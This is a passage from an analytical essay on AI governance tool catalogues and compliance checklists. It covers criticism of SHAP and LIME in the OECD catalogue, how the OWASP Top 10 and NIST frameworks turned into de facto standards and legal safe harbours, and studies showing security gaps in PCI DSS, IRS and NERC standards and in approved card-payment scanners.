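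Honest users do misunderstand SHAP values. In a survey cited in Kaye and Dixon's review, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values represented. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, without understanding the output. These were specialists, so a compliance officer reading the same output would probably do no better.

### The case for the methods

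SHAP's defenders can cite a theorem that, among methods that divide a prediction into credits that add up, only SHAP satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. This is an advantage over scores invented because they looked sensible. But the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the model outputs when features are missing. Each choice has its own unique solution. In the example with the copied feature, one choice gave the two features credits of 1 and 0, and the other gave them one half each.

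A more practical defence is that developers use these methods to find faults. If SHAP ranks a patient's record number as important to a prediction, the developer can guess that something has gone wrong, remove the number, retrain the model and see what changes. The explanation only has to suggest a good experiment. SHAP and LIME suit this work because they run on almost any type of model and have accessible documentation. Even some critics in the literature that Kaye and Dixon review accept that SHAP gives useful insight into models and data, though they warn that misapplying it leads to wrong conclusions.

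The dispute is therefore mostly about how these methods are used. SHAP is a decent aid for a developer who will check its hints, but it is poor evidence that a model treats people fairly. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers would avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read directly. Nobody in this debate needs catalogues to drop SHAP or LIME, but critics can reasonably ask that the entries warn readers which uses are unsafe.

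### What the OECD said, and what it lists now

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, replied to the criticism in the article by Andrews. She said the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but that it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. She added that the OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with tools, and that it took feedback on particular ones, including options for red-teaming SHAP and LIME (deliberately trying to make them fail).

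This was a friendly reply to criticism. Dixon, who had helped create the catalogue, told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to work with the World Privacy Forum, and that a concentrated effort could meaningfully improve AI governance tools within six months.

Two and a half years later, in July 2026, the OECD's account of how it runs the catalogue still described no way to report a faulty method. Critics could, however, propose changes through a link on most entries, or put their objections in a use case.

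At least ten of the fifteen disputed entries were still in the OECD catalogue between September 2025 and June 2026. They include the fairness toolkits *Aequitas* and *IBM AI Fairness 360*, and *Microsoft InterpretML*, a toolkit that offers both SHAP and LIME. They also include the metric entries for SHAP and LIME, the tool entries *SHAP* and *lime*, and three metrics based on Shapley values. The fairness toolkits, InterpretML and the SHAP and LIME metrics carried the catalogue's general disclaimer but no warning about the method itself.

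Some descriptions are more favourable. In February 2026 the OECD called SHAP "a theoretically sound approach" that distributes the difference in predictions "fairly" among the features. It also listed "feature independence" among the desirable properties that SHAP satisfies, but independence depends on the data, and no method can guarantee it. In the earlier example, the copied feature is not independent of the original, and that is where SHAP becomes ambiguous. Another version of the OECD entry says, more neutrally, that SHAP assigns each feature an importance value for a particular prediction, and that theory shows only one solution of this kind has a set of desirable properties.

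The OECD's LIME entry goes further. It explains the steps well, then says LIME can "accurately capture the decision-making process of the original model" around a given case. It calls LIME "a powerful tool" that helps people "understand and trust" a model's decisions in healthcare, finance and law, where a misleading explanation would do the most harm. Perset had agreed with the concerns about LIME roughly two years earlier.

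This is probably carelessness more than advocacy. The separate tool entry for LIME has tags such as "ai auditing" and "validation of ai model" but no description, which an organisation trying to defend LIME would have written. Another entry, the OECD's *mlr*, has LIME's one-line description, apparently by mistake.

The OECD has since begun to publish something that looks like an assessment. Its entry for *explainX/explainx*, a toolkit for explaining models that its automated system found in September 2026, includes an "AI Validation Analysis" with a score of 4 out of 5. The analysis rests on the tool's stated goal of explaining model behaviour and on its developers' statement that it can "surface bias", though it includes a caveat that this does not fully guarantee fairness. The score seems to measure how well the tool's purpose matches the OECD's principles, and the entry includes no test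 of the tool's accuracy. Yet most people who see "Validation Score: 4/5" will think that somebody checked whether the tool works, despite the usual disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

### Does anybody test whether the tools work?

The OECD could have based its judgements on published research, if that research existed. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) looked for it in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysing 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, including design playbooks, documentation templates and software for testing fairness. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies, and most assessed whether people found the tool usable.

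A tool can be easy to use and still achieve nothing. Berman and colleagues reserve the word "effectiveness" for a causal link between using a tool in some setting and getting the promised result. Their example is a template for documenting datasets, which is meant to make development more transparent, reduce misuse of data and improve accountability. Researchers could test its usability by checking whether developers can fill it in, but to test its effectiveness they would have to find out whether a company that adopts it misuses data less often as a result. That requires a way to measure misuse and some idea of what would have happened without the template.

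Studies like that are expensive, and many goals have no agreed measure. People still disagree about what fairness is, so they will disagree about whether a tool improved it. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and all three had developed tools of this kind, so they know how hard it is to find the money and persuade practitioners to take part. They also acknowledge that too much emphasis on evaluation could suppress new ideas. The study covered only public documents, so companies may have unpublished results, but those don't help someone choosing from a catalogue.

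A public body can maintain a list of methods and grade the evidence for them at the same time. The US Department of Education's research institute does this through the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the quality of studies on teaching methods and tells schools what the evidence supports. Schools vary at least as much as software companies do. Berman and colleagues call education an imperfect comparison, partly because it has had decades of public oversight and AI development has had very little.

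The user reports in the OECD catalogue don't make up for the missing studies. As of December 2025 it had no user reports for Aequitas or AI Fairness 360, although both are well-known toolkits. The entry for SHAP has a use case from the chipmaker Nvidia about explaining credit-risk models. According to Kaye and Dixon, the British government's Portfolio has a case study with the same title, and its subtitle promotes accelerated computing, which Nvidia sells, as the way to run SHAP at scale. Nvidia's account may well be accurate, but its commercial interest makes it a poor source on whether SHAP is worth running.

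### Protected, or just not checked?

If listing had protected these methods from scrutiny, there should be some evidence of it. For example, researchers might have stopped testing SHAP once the OECD listed it, sellers or users of the methods might cite the catalogue in response to criticism, or the OECD might have argued with its critics.

There is little evidence that listing protected weak methods from criticism. Kaye and Dixon found abundant academic criticism of SHAP and LIME, and say that technical experts discuss the problems openly. The OECD agreed with its critics. Vendors such as Holistic AI use the catalogue in their marketing, but Holistic AI was advertising its products, not defending a method against criticism.

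The timing also suggests that the catalogue did not cause SHAP's popularity. LIME appeared in 2016, and SHAP was gaining popularity from about 2017. In 2020 researchers asked people at 30 organisations how they explained their models, and Shapley values were the most common form of the most common technique. The OECD did not publish the framework behind its catalogue until 2021, when SHAP was already the standard choice. SHAP would almost certainly have remained popular even if the OECD had never listed it.

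The evidence fits a general lack of scrutiny much better than the idea that listing protected weak methods from it. The OECD lacked the capacity to check methods before listing them and did not add warnings afterwards. Few people anywhere were testing whether such tools achieve their aims.

The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker kind of protection, in which researchers still criticize a listed method but its users don't hear about it. Kaye and Dixon observe that academic criticism has not reached everyone who uses, publishes or regulates these tools. Someone who first learns of LIME from the OECD reads the praise without the criticism, and may never look for more. This problem is more likely with the four-fifths rule than with SHAP, because a user can see that a chart comes from SHAP but may not know that a "bias remover" contains an American hiring rule.

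Researchers would find it difficult to measure whether listing protects weak methods, because the OECD collects popular GitHub projects automatically. Listed methods would tend to outlast unlisted ones even if listing did nothing, because they already had more users. Researchers could get around this by comparing projects just above the popularity threshold with those just below it, which should be nearly identical except that the OECD collected only the first group. If the listed projects kept their users for longer after serious faults were found in both groups, that would be fairly good evidence that listing helped them survive. The OECD would first have to say which of its two published thresholds it applies, and researchers would have to exclude projects added through the web form.

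## By what steps does a voluntary list become something firms must satisfy?

Whether listing protects a weak method matters much more if firms have to use the list. A government can make a list compulsory directly, but a voluntary list can also get there gradually, as several groups adopt it for their own reasons:

1. A respected body publishes a list. It wants to spread knowledge, and busy people are more likely to read a short list than a long manual.
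2. Buyers copy the list into questionnaires and contracts, because they need to compare suppliers and can't test every product themselves.
3. Vendors build products that map to the list, because buyers are asking about it.
4. Auditors use the list as a template. This is cheaper than designing a new examination for each client, and an auditor who followed a well-known list is easier to defend if something goes wrong.
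5. Legislatures and courts give firms credit for following the list, because they need some way to tell whether a firm took reasonable care.

These steps can happen even if nobody involved thinks the list is complete or especially good. Their order can also vary, since vendors may act before buyers do, and a legislature can adopt a framework that few auditors use.

### How the OWASP Top 10 became a standard

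The OWASP Top 10 has gone through most of these steps. It lists the most serious security risks in web applications. OWASP first published it in 2003 and revises it every three or four years. The first entry in the 2025 edition is broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions that should be closed to them. For example, a customer might change the account number in a web address and see somebody else's invoices.

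OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" but concedes that organisations have used it as a de facto standard from the start. The Top 10 team says on OWASP's supplementary site that the list has become a "pseudo standard", which people use as a baseline for compliance, education and vendor tools.

In Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), Andrew van der Stock, a lead author of the OWASP Top 10, recalls writing at the front of the 2007 edition that it was not a standard and that nobody should use it as one. People used it as one anyway. He blames the list's approachability, because it has only ten items, at least in theory, and readers conclude that those ten are all they need to do. This is a bad sign for the OECD, which relies on a disclaimer at the foot of its catalogue's pages.

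But OWASP also urged all companies to adopt the list. Its archived wiki describes adoption as perhaps the most effective first step towards a culture that produces secure code. The wiki also names prominent users, including Microsoft, which used the list to measure the coverage of its secure development process, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which used it as part of PCI DSS, the payment card standard. Some of OWASP's advice therefore reached shops as part of a standard that the card brands could enforce.

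MITRE is a non-profit that maintains a dictionary of software weaknesses. Its *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, which covers a pre-release version of the latest list, suggests that customers can use the list to ask developers to meet minimum expectations for secure code. This is sensible advice for a customer with no security staff, but it also turns an awareness document into a condition of sale. The suggestion doesn't show how many contracts include such a condition.

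Vendors quickly adopted the 2025 edition. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 2025* advertises a security product whose automated fixes are "mapped to OWASP Top 10 2025", and describes teams that use the list to decide what their security tests cover. The security firm UltraViolet Cyber told readers of its *OWASP Top 10 2025 and What It Means for Modern AppSec Programs* that so many organisations follow the list that its priorities are "now effectively required".

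UltraViolet Cyber sells security services, so it benefits if customers believe this. Yet such a claim can become true, because customers who believe it will start demanding compliance from suppliers. Some vendors are more careful. Shah, writing for the security company Aikido, tells readers that the Top 10 is not a full standard and refers them to more thorough models.

OWASP objects to much of this marketing. Its archived wiki warns product companies to be extremely careful about claiming to "ensure compliance" with the Top 10, and its later guidance discourages any claim of full coverage because "it's simply untrue". But OWASP gives the list away and has no contract with the companies that cite it in their advertising, so it can do little more than object.

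Auditors and compliance staff need something more detailed than the ten headings of the OWASP Top 10, and other organisations supply it. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) is a 52-page table that links each of the ten risks to specific controls. A company that already tracks its controls in one place can use the table to see which of them are relevant. This saves a lot of work, but it also turns broad warnings into rows that somebody can tick.

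### Why some of the ten resist testing

The main problem with using the Top 10 as a checklist is that OWASP chose the items because they are dangerous, and some of the most dangerous things are very hard to test. Its guidance on the 2021 edition gives the example of insecure design, meaning flaws in a system's plan rather than its code, which most forms of testing cannot cover.

The other example is logging and monitoring, meaning whether a company records suspicious activity and notices it. A program that scans source code can find places where logging is missing, but it may not show whether the existing logs capture the events that matter. A tester who attacks a copy of the system learns little about how the real one is monitored, because companies rarely monitor test copies in the same way. An auditor has to interview staff and examine a sample of past responses to incidents to find out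 whether monitoring works, which probably costs more than running a scanner.

In *OWASP Top 10 2025*, Dominik Holzapfel of the security company NVISO assesses the 2025 edition from the point of view of a penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its application from outside. He identifies three categories as highly relevant to an ordinary test: access control, injection (tricking an application into running an attacker's commands) and authentication. Insecure design and logging fall outside the normal scope, and testers can examine most of the others only in part. He concludes that it is unwise either to offer or to request a test "according to the Top 10".

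Suppose an online shop asks for such a test anyway and gets a clean report. The tester may have tested access control and injection well, but nobody has checked whether the shop would notice an intruder. A customer who reads "tested against the OWASP Top 10" will assume the test covered that too.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) bases eight of its ten categories on test data from more than 2.8 million applications. The other two come from a survey of security practitioners and developers, because the data mostly cover what automated tools can find. A reliable test for a new weakness can take years to develop, and OWASP says that some important risks may never have one.

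Logging and alerting is on the list because of the survey, and the authors expect the data will always understate it. Software supply chain failures, such as an attacker tampering with a component that many applications share, appear in the data less often than any other category, but they have the highest average scores for how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage follows. A list limited to what auditors can easily count might have left them out.

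While preparing the 2021 edition, the OWASP team tested ranking single weaknesses on the contributed data alone. Brian Glas, one of the lead authors, published the result on OWASP's supplementary site. The top two were "reachable assertion" and "divide by zero", both fairly obscure programming errors. The team decided that such a list would not help with awareness, training or baselines, so it grouped related weaknesses into categories.

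The categories have since become broader, which makes them better for teaching and worse for auditing. In 2021, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, was the survey's top choice and got its own category. The 2025 list merged it into broken access control, which now covers 40 kinds of weakness. A customer who sees a tick beside "broken access control" therefore can't tell how many of the 40 anyone checked for.

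OWASP offers an alternative to the Top 10, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which consists of testable requirements. OWASP says the ASVS is the only acceptable choice for tool vendors, and NVISO bases its own assessments on it. But the Top 10 is still much easier to remember and to put in a contract, and publishing a better standard does not seem to have been enough to stop people from using the simpler one.

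### Legal credit, and Ohio's safe harbour

Firms have a different kind of reason to follow a list once doing so helps them in court. The usual example in cybersecurity is Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which gives a business an affirmative defence (one the business itself has to prove) against certain lawsuits over data breaches.

Suppose hackers steal customer records from an Ohio retailer, and the customers sue it for careless security. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the retailer can defeat the claim if it followed a written cybersecurity programme and can show that the programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The programme's design must also address anticipated threats, and its scale must suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of better tools. The defence applies only to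 tort claims, such as negligence, so it doesn't help if a customer sues for breach of contract.

The Ohio statute lists six frameworks or families of guidance. Three come from NIST, including the Cybersecurity Framework, and the others include the ISO 27000 series on information security. The payment card standard, PCI DSS, also counts, but only for a firm that also conforms to one of the six. PCI DSS drew on the OWASP Top 10, an awareness document, so the Top 10 may have had a small, indirect part in a legal defence.

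When the publisher of a framework revises it, Ohio businesses have one year to conform to the new version. NIST, which is not a regulator, can therefore, without a vote by the state legislature, change what an Ohio business must do to keep its defence.

Other states have copied the idea, but their laws differ greatly, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). Connecticut protects firms only from punitive damages. Utah also protects a firm that designs a reasonable programme of its own, so the recognised frameworks are optional even for a firm that wants the defence. Iowa requires a firm to spend at least as much on security as its maximum probable loss, which Quinn Emanuel thinks will make the law much less useful.

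The number of such laws depends on what one counts. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) lists six states, including Tennessee. But according to Quinn Emanuel, Tennessee protects companies from class actions over a breach unless they were grossly negligent or worse, whether or not they followed any framework. Texas passed a data-breach law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, while the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

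A firm that qualifies may still find it hard to prove that it does. The law firm Vorys points out in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A business that wants to be ready for a lawsuit therefore has a good reason to pay an outside assessor or buy compliance software. Legal credit thus creates more work for the auditors and vendors who helped establish the list.

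### Choi's argument against borrowing NIST's guidance

Ohio's approach assumes that conforming to a framework has a definite meaning. Bryan Choi (2025) argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that conforming to NIST's frameworks does not. A standard of care has to separate careful firms from careless ones, but NIST designed its frameworks so that almost any firm can use them.

Choi's example is the advice in version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework to fix newly identified vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For details, the framework refers to a longer NIST document, under which each organisation chooses which metrics to monitor, how often to monitor them, and how quickly it must repair flaws. One company could allow two days for a serious flaw and another a year, and both could say they follow the framework.

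The framework's four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", don't solve the problem. Choi notes that they have no measured relationship to how likely a firm is to suffer a breach, and that two firms in the same tier may have little in common. NIST encourages firms to move up only if the benefits justify the cost. He argues that adopting a framework usually just means a firm has written a justification for what it already does.

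Choi argues that NIST has already tried to write stricter standards. After a 1965 law required it to develop uniform federal standards for computing, NIST published 27 in the first decade and 97 in the second, on matters from magnetic tape to encryption. It has since withdrawn nearly all of them. Even when its authority was greatest, NIST could not find meaningful agreement among experts on standards for software quality. Choi therefore thinks that the newer frameworks are flexible because of a real gap in knowledge, and that a legislature can't fill that gap by citing NIST.

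He extends this to AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to measure risks, but leaves them to choose the metrics and thresholds by human judgement. NIST has also left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, so a law that treats following the framework as proof of care would assume that it works before NIST has established that it does.

Choi's criticism is strong against a law that protects firms merely for adopting a framework, but weaker against Ohio's, which also requires a programme designed to meet anticipated threats and suited to the firm's size and data. Under Ohio's law, a judge could decide that a year is too long to leave a serious flaw open, whatever the firm's own documents allow. But the judge would then be deciding what was reasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case, and the firm would get little of the certainty that the safe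 harbour was supposed to provide. Relying more on the framework to decide the case would make it easier for a careless firm to win.

There is a reasonable case for safe harbours as incentives. A small business with no written security programme might write one to get the protection, and a mediocre programme is probably better than none. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, presents them as a route to cybersecurity reform, beginning with the healthcare industry's exposure to attacks. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) describe Ohio's law as a reward for companies that invest in recognised frameworks. According to Choi, they also found that state laws seemed to be converging on a combination of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and controls from the Center for Internet Security, another non-profit.

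Choi considers a version of this defence in which an easy framework attracts firms so that NIST can raise the requirements later. He finds it plausible but notes that NIST has not used its revisions to add objective metrics. Adding them now would be hard without losing some of the firms that like the framework because it requires so little.

### Colorado gave credit for an AI framework, then withdrew it

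Colorado tried a similar approach in its 2024 AI Act, which required businesses to take reasonable care when they used AI for consequential decisions about people. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a business could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI framework. LawFuel, a legal news site, also mentions programmes that follow ISO/IEC 42001. So within about a year and a half of its publication, NIST's voluntary framework, which NIST says is not a checklist, had become a way to satisfy a legal duty.

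That is no longer the law. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about consumers, and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights.

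Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the obligation to run a risk management programme, and the affirmative defences. These changes are connected, because a safe harbour is useful only if firms could otherwise be liable. Once Colorado removed the duty, firms no longer needed a programme based on NIST's framework to show compliance with that law.

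Colorado's reversal shows that the last step can be undone, though other legislatures may well choose differently. It probably had less effect on the earlier steps, since a repeal doesn't remove the questionnaires and software that companies have already built around a framework.

The new law also leaves discrimination by AI systems to existing anti-discrimination law. A company facing such a claim can still show a judge its NIST-based programme and argue that it behaved responsibly, but no statute sets how much weight the judge must give that evidence.

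### How courts and auditors come to accept the paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of what courts do in that position. She called it legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. The process starts with a vague rule, such as American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without telling employers exactly how to comply. Employers responded with visible structures such as written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers came to regard these as what compliance looks like, and eventually judges did too.

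In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred from the existence of a structure that there was no discrimination, without asking whether the structure worked. Deference became more common over the period.

That is good evidence about how judges reason, but it can't show how often they were wrong, since some of the employers may have had excellent complaint procedures. The cases that reach a written opinion are also unusual, because employers whose procedures were obviously a sham had a strong reason to settle. If more of those employers settled over time, deference would have risen in the remaining opinions even if judges had not become more trusting.

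Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing spread from company accounts to areas such as hospitals and universities, where quality is much harder to observe. Auditors who can't inspect quality directly tend to inspect the organisation's systems for managing it. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want to see. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people whether or not they reveal much.

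The logging item in the OWASP Top 10 fits his description. An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that a company has a logging policy, but to find out whether staff would notice an attack, the auditor has to interview people and review past incidents. An auditor on a fixed fee will be tempted to check only the policy.

Power's account is hard to test, because an audit that finds nothing wrong could be an empty ritual or could reflect a well-run company. Even a ritual audit can do some good, since a firm that writes an incident plan only to please an auditor still has a plan when an incident happens. Showing whether such audits make systems safer on average would require data on breaches.

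### How far the OECD catalogue has travelled

For the OECD catalogue, the evidence is strongest for the early steps from voluntary list to requirement. The OECD has published the list, and vendors such as Holistic AI advertise their place on it. The British government's guidance also refers readers to it, which gives it official support but imposes no obligation. A purchasing rule or court decision that accepted a listing as proof of care would be much stronger evidence that the list was becoming a requirement.

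The catalogue is also badly suited to the later steps. The test in Ohio's law is whether a programme conforms to the current version of a framework, and nobody can conform to a list of options. Choi complains that almost anybody can claim to follow NIST's frameworks. A law that gave credit for using the catalogue would have a worse version of this problem, because a listed training course for managers would count as much as a bias toolkit run on every model.

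Lawmakers looking for a list to borrow are therefore more likely to go directly to a framework or standard, as Colorado's lawmakers did with NIST's framework. A listing might matter more to a small vendor with an unknown product, because the vendor can't rely on a reputation like NIST's.

The catalogue already lists products that help firms prepare for audits, including the map of duties under the EU's AI Act. In that case, the pressure to comply comes from the Act, and the catalogue only helps people find the map.

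The catalogue itself could more plausibly become a requirement through questionnaires. A purchasing department could ask suppliers whether they use a tool from the OECD catalogue, a question that is easy to ask and sounds rigorous. Nearly every supplier could truthfully answer yes, because even the beginner's spreadsheet program would count. By contrast, a supplier who took a question about the OWASP Top 10 seriously would have to think about the ten real dangers it lists.

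## Are organisations that satisfy a security checklist secure?

Legislators who pass laws like Ohio's, and customers who ask suppliers for a certificate, assume that a business which follows a recognised list is reasonably secure. The usual counterexample is Target, an American retail chain, which auditors certified as compliant with the payment card standard, PCI DSS, in September 2013 and which suffered a large data breach that November.

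The breach alone can't show whether the standard left something out, the auditors missed a violation, or Target let its security slip after the audit. Such lapses seem to be common. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) describes organisations that improve their security just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one.

### What the standards leave out

Stevens and colleagues asked what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard exactly as written and did nothing more. They studied three American standards. IRS Publication 1075 covers federal tax records held by government agencies, PCI DSS covers payment cards, and CIP 007-6 is one of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards for the electricity grid.

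Six researchers, with an average of 14 years in digital security, read the standards. At least three separately read each standard line by line and logged every phrase that could lead to a security problem. They then compared notes and dropped any issue on which they did not all agree. Their separate findings matched well, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

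The researchers identified 148 concerns and asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of them. Experts could confirm a concern if they had seen the problem or its consequences. Otherwise, they could say it was plausible elsewhere or reject it.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
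| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Many of the concerns were about omissions. The tax standard explained how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but did not require technicians to check the backup first, so they could reinstall the attacker's way in. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing flaws found in penetration tests and did not assign responsibility for fixing them. The grid standard required companies to keep event logs for 90 days, although intruders can go unnoticed in a network for years.

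A few rules encouraged worse security. PCI DSS had extra audit checks for firms that used certain kinds of monitoring, so a firm without that monitoring had fewer ways to fail. The tax standard let an agency stop protecting tax data if it replaced the data with the same information from another source. The standard also still required regular password changes, which experts had come to regard as harmful.

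Another problem with PCI DSS was that it applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a firm could pass with no security anywhere else. An attacker could break into the unprotected part and try to move from there to the part with card data.

The researchers rated 28 of the 148 concerns as high or extremely high risk, and the rest as moderate or low. The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 concerns they were given, but the researchers had deliberately included a larger share of the serious ones, so this doesn't mean that about three quarters of all 148 are real. Only one expert assessed the payment standard, and only one assessed the grid standard.

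The grid expert, who had helped write NERC's standards, confirmed very little. He explained that related documents fill many of the gaps, so reading one alone makes the whole set look weaker than it is. The two experts on the tax standard, who worked for New York City's cyber security office, could check their own network. They found most of the problems there, but also defences that the standard did not require, such as a board that had to approve each new piece of software and an alarm that went off whenever an unknown device connected.

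The study is good evidence that organisations can comply perfectly with a standard and still have security gaps. It doesn't measure how often those gaps lead to breaches, or whether the same organisations would be worse off without a standard. They probably would be, since even a standard with 46 flaws contains hundreds of sensible instructions.

All four experts had first-hand experience of auditors using the documents line by line, which supports the assumption that people follow them to the letter, even though NIST has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to serve as audit checklists. Three auditors used them this way at the New York office in early 2018, after the compliance team had spent about four months preparing.

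The penalties also give organisations a reason to do no more than the standard requires. NERC can fine a power company up to $1 million a day, and according to the grid expert it fines companies even for violations they discover and report themselves. A company that looks hard for weaknesses may therefore be fined for what it finds. The expert also said that owners of power systems are reluctant to add equipment for storing logs, partly because each new device could lead to another fine.

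### Reporting a flaw in a standard

Programmers who find a flaw in software can report it to a public database, which numbers the flaw and alerts users. Stevens and colleagues found no equivalent for flaws in standards, and the OECD describes none for its catalogue. The organisations that run the software databases told the researchers that compliance documents were outside their remit. The researchers tried to contact the Internal Revenue Service nine times over three months and received only automated responses. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, until its external affairs office told them to stop communicating.

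The researchers did better where they had an inside contact. A member organisation of the PCI Security Standards Council passed their findings to the group drafting version 4 of PCI DSS. They then heard that the draft already extended the rules beyond the part of the network with card data, as they had recommended. The grid expert promised to raise their points at the next revision of NERC's standards, which was years away.

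About half of the concerns in the tax standard came from a single section, which the IRS had copied from an old edition of NIST's guidance. NIST had since updated its own text twice. If someone reports a flaw to the original publisher, the publisher may therefore fix its own text while every copy stays unchanged.

### A list of approved scanners

The payment card industry also has something much closer to a catalogue of tools. Most shops that take cards online need a quarterly security scan, in which a company probes their website from outside. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes a list of approved scanning vendors, which had 97 names in April 2019. Unlike the OECD, the council tests applicants before listing them by having them scan a prepared website.

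The scans matter most for small shops. Only merchants with more than a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, so the rest rely on the scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested whether the scanners find security flaws. They built an online shop with software that real merchants use, planted 35 flaws in it, and connected it to a fake payment service. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. The other six were in how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers unencrypted, and nobody could see them from outside.

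The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only what the scan required, and repeated this until the shop passed. Then they counted the flaws that remained. They did this with six scanners, four of them on the approved list.

| Scanner | Approved? | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
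| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had major flaws. None detected that it sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or that its login forms let an attacker send commands to the database. In the paper's detailed results, five of the six broke the council's scanning rules, though its abstract says all six did.

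Part of the failure was technical, because some flaws are hard to detect from outside. Each scanner did test the shop, sending it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners on flaws that the others had missed, and together these found only two.

That excuse doesn't cover flaws that a scanner found and then waived. Every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The council's rules make this an automatic failure, but only two scanners required a fix. Scanners 1 and 4 waived seven of the flaws they had found.

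The scanners' prices didn't reliably indicate how rigorous they were. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results at very different prices because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology. The $250 scanner required more fixes than the $2,995 one. Merchants couldn't use these results to choose a scanner, because Rahaman and colleagues withheld the scanners' names. Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, which protects weak tools from scrutiny far more directly than being on a list does.

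### Who wants a strict scanner?

The merchant chooses and pays for the scanner, and needs a pass to show the bank. A strict scanner makes getting that pass slower and more expensive. The strictest one in the test raised a false alarm about the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get certified. A merchant who had that experience might well choose another company next time.

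This gives scanners a commercial reason to be lenient, but a test of six scanners can't show that leniency wins customers. Merchants' incentives would also change if a breach were likely enough, because card brands can fine a merchant whose violations led to one.

The council can counteract this, since it decides which scanners stay on the list. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test websites to stop scanners from learning the answers, and that it routinely warns or removes scanners based on customer feedback. That feedback is probably biased, because customers have more reason to complain about a scanner that fails them than about one that passes them too easily. The council also sent the paper to the companies that run its tests.

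The questionnaires are even easier to game. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, though the merchant may pay later if there is a breach.

To see how real shops compared, Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 websites that take card payments. They could test for only 17 of the flaws, because more aggressive tests might have disrupted the businesses. Even so, 86% of the sites had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

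The most common disqualifying violation, found on 63% of the sites, was loading a script from another company without checking that nobody had altered it. An altered script can steal card numbers, but this flaw is less alarming than an open database because an attacker first has to find a way to alter the script. The 86% doesn't depend entirely on this flaw. At least 43% of the sites would have failed without it, because they had two or more disqualifying violations. More immediate dangers were rarer, with 14% of the sites sending sensitive information unencrypted and 5% leaving a database open to connections from the internet.

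The researchers also had to assume that these shops had passed their scans, since merchants don't usually publish the results. Some may have been operating without a valid certificate because their banks never checked. In that case the banks' enforcement failed, and the scanners may not have been to blame.

A bank would have learned little about Target's security from even a perfect external scan. Target lost the details of 40 million cards because of insecure practices in its internal networks, which a scan from outside mostly can't detect.

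### Delve and the market in quick certificates

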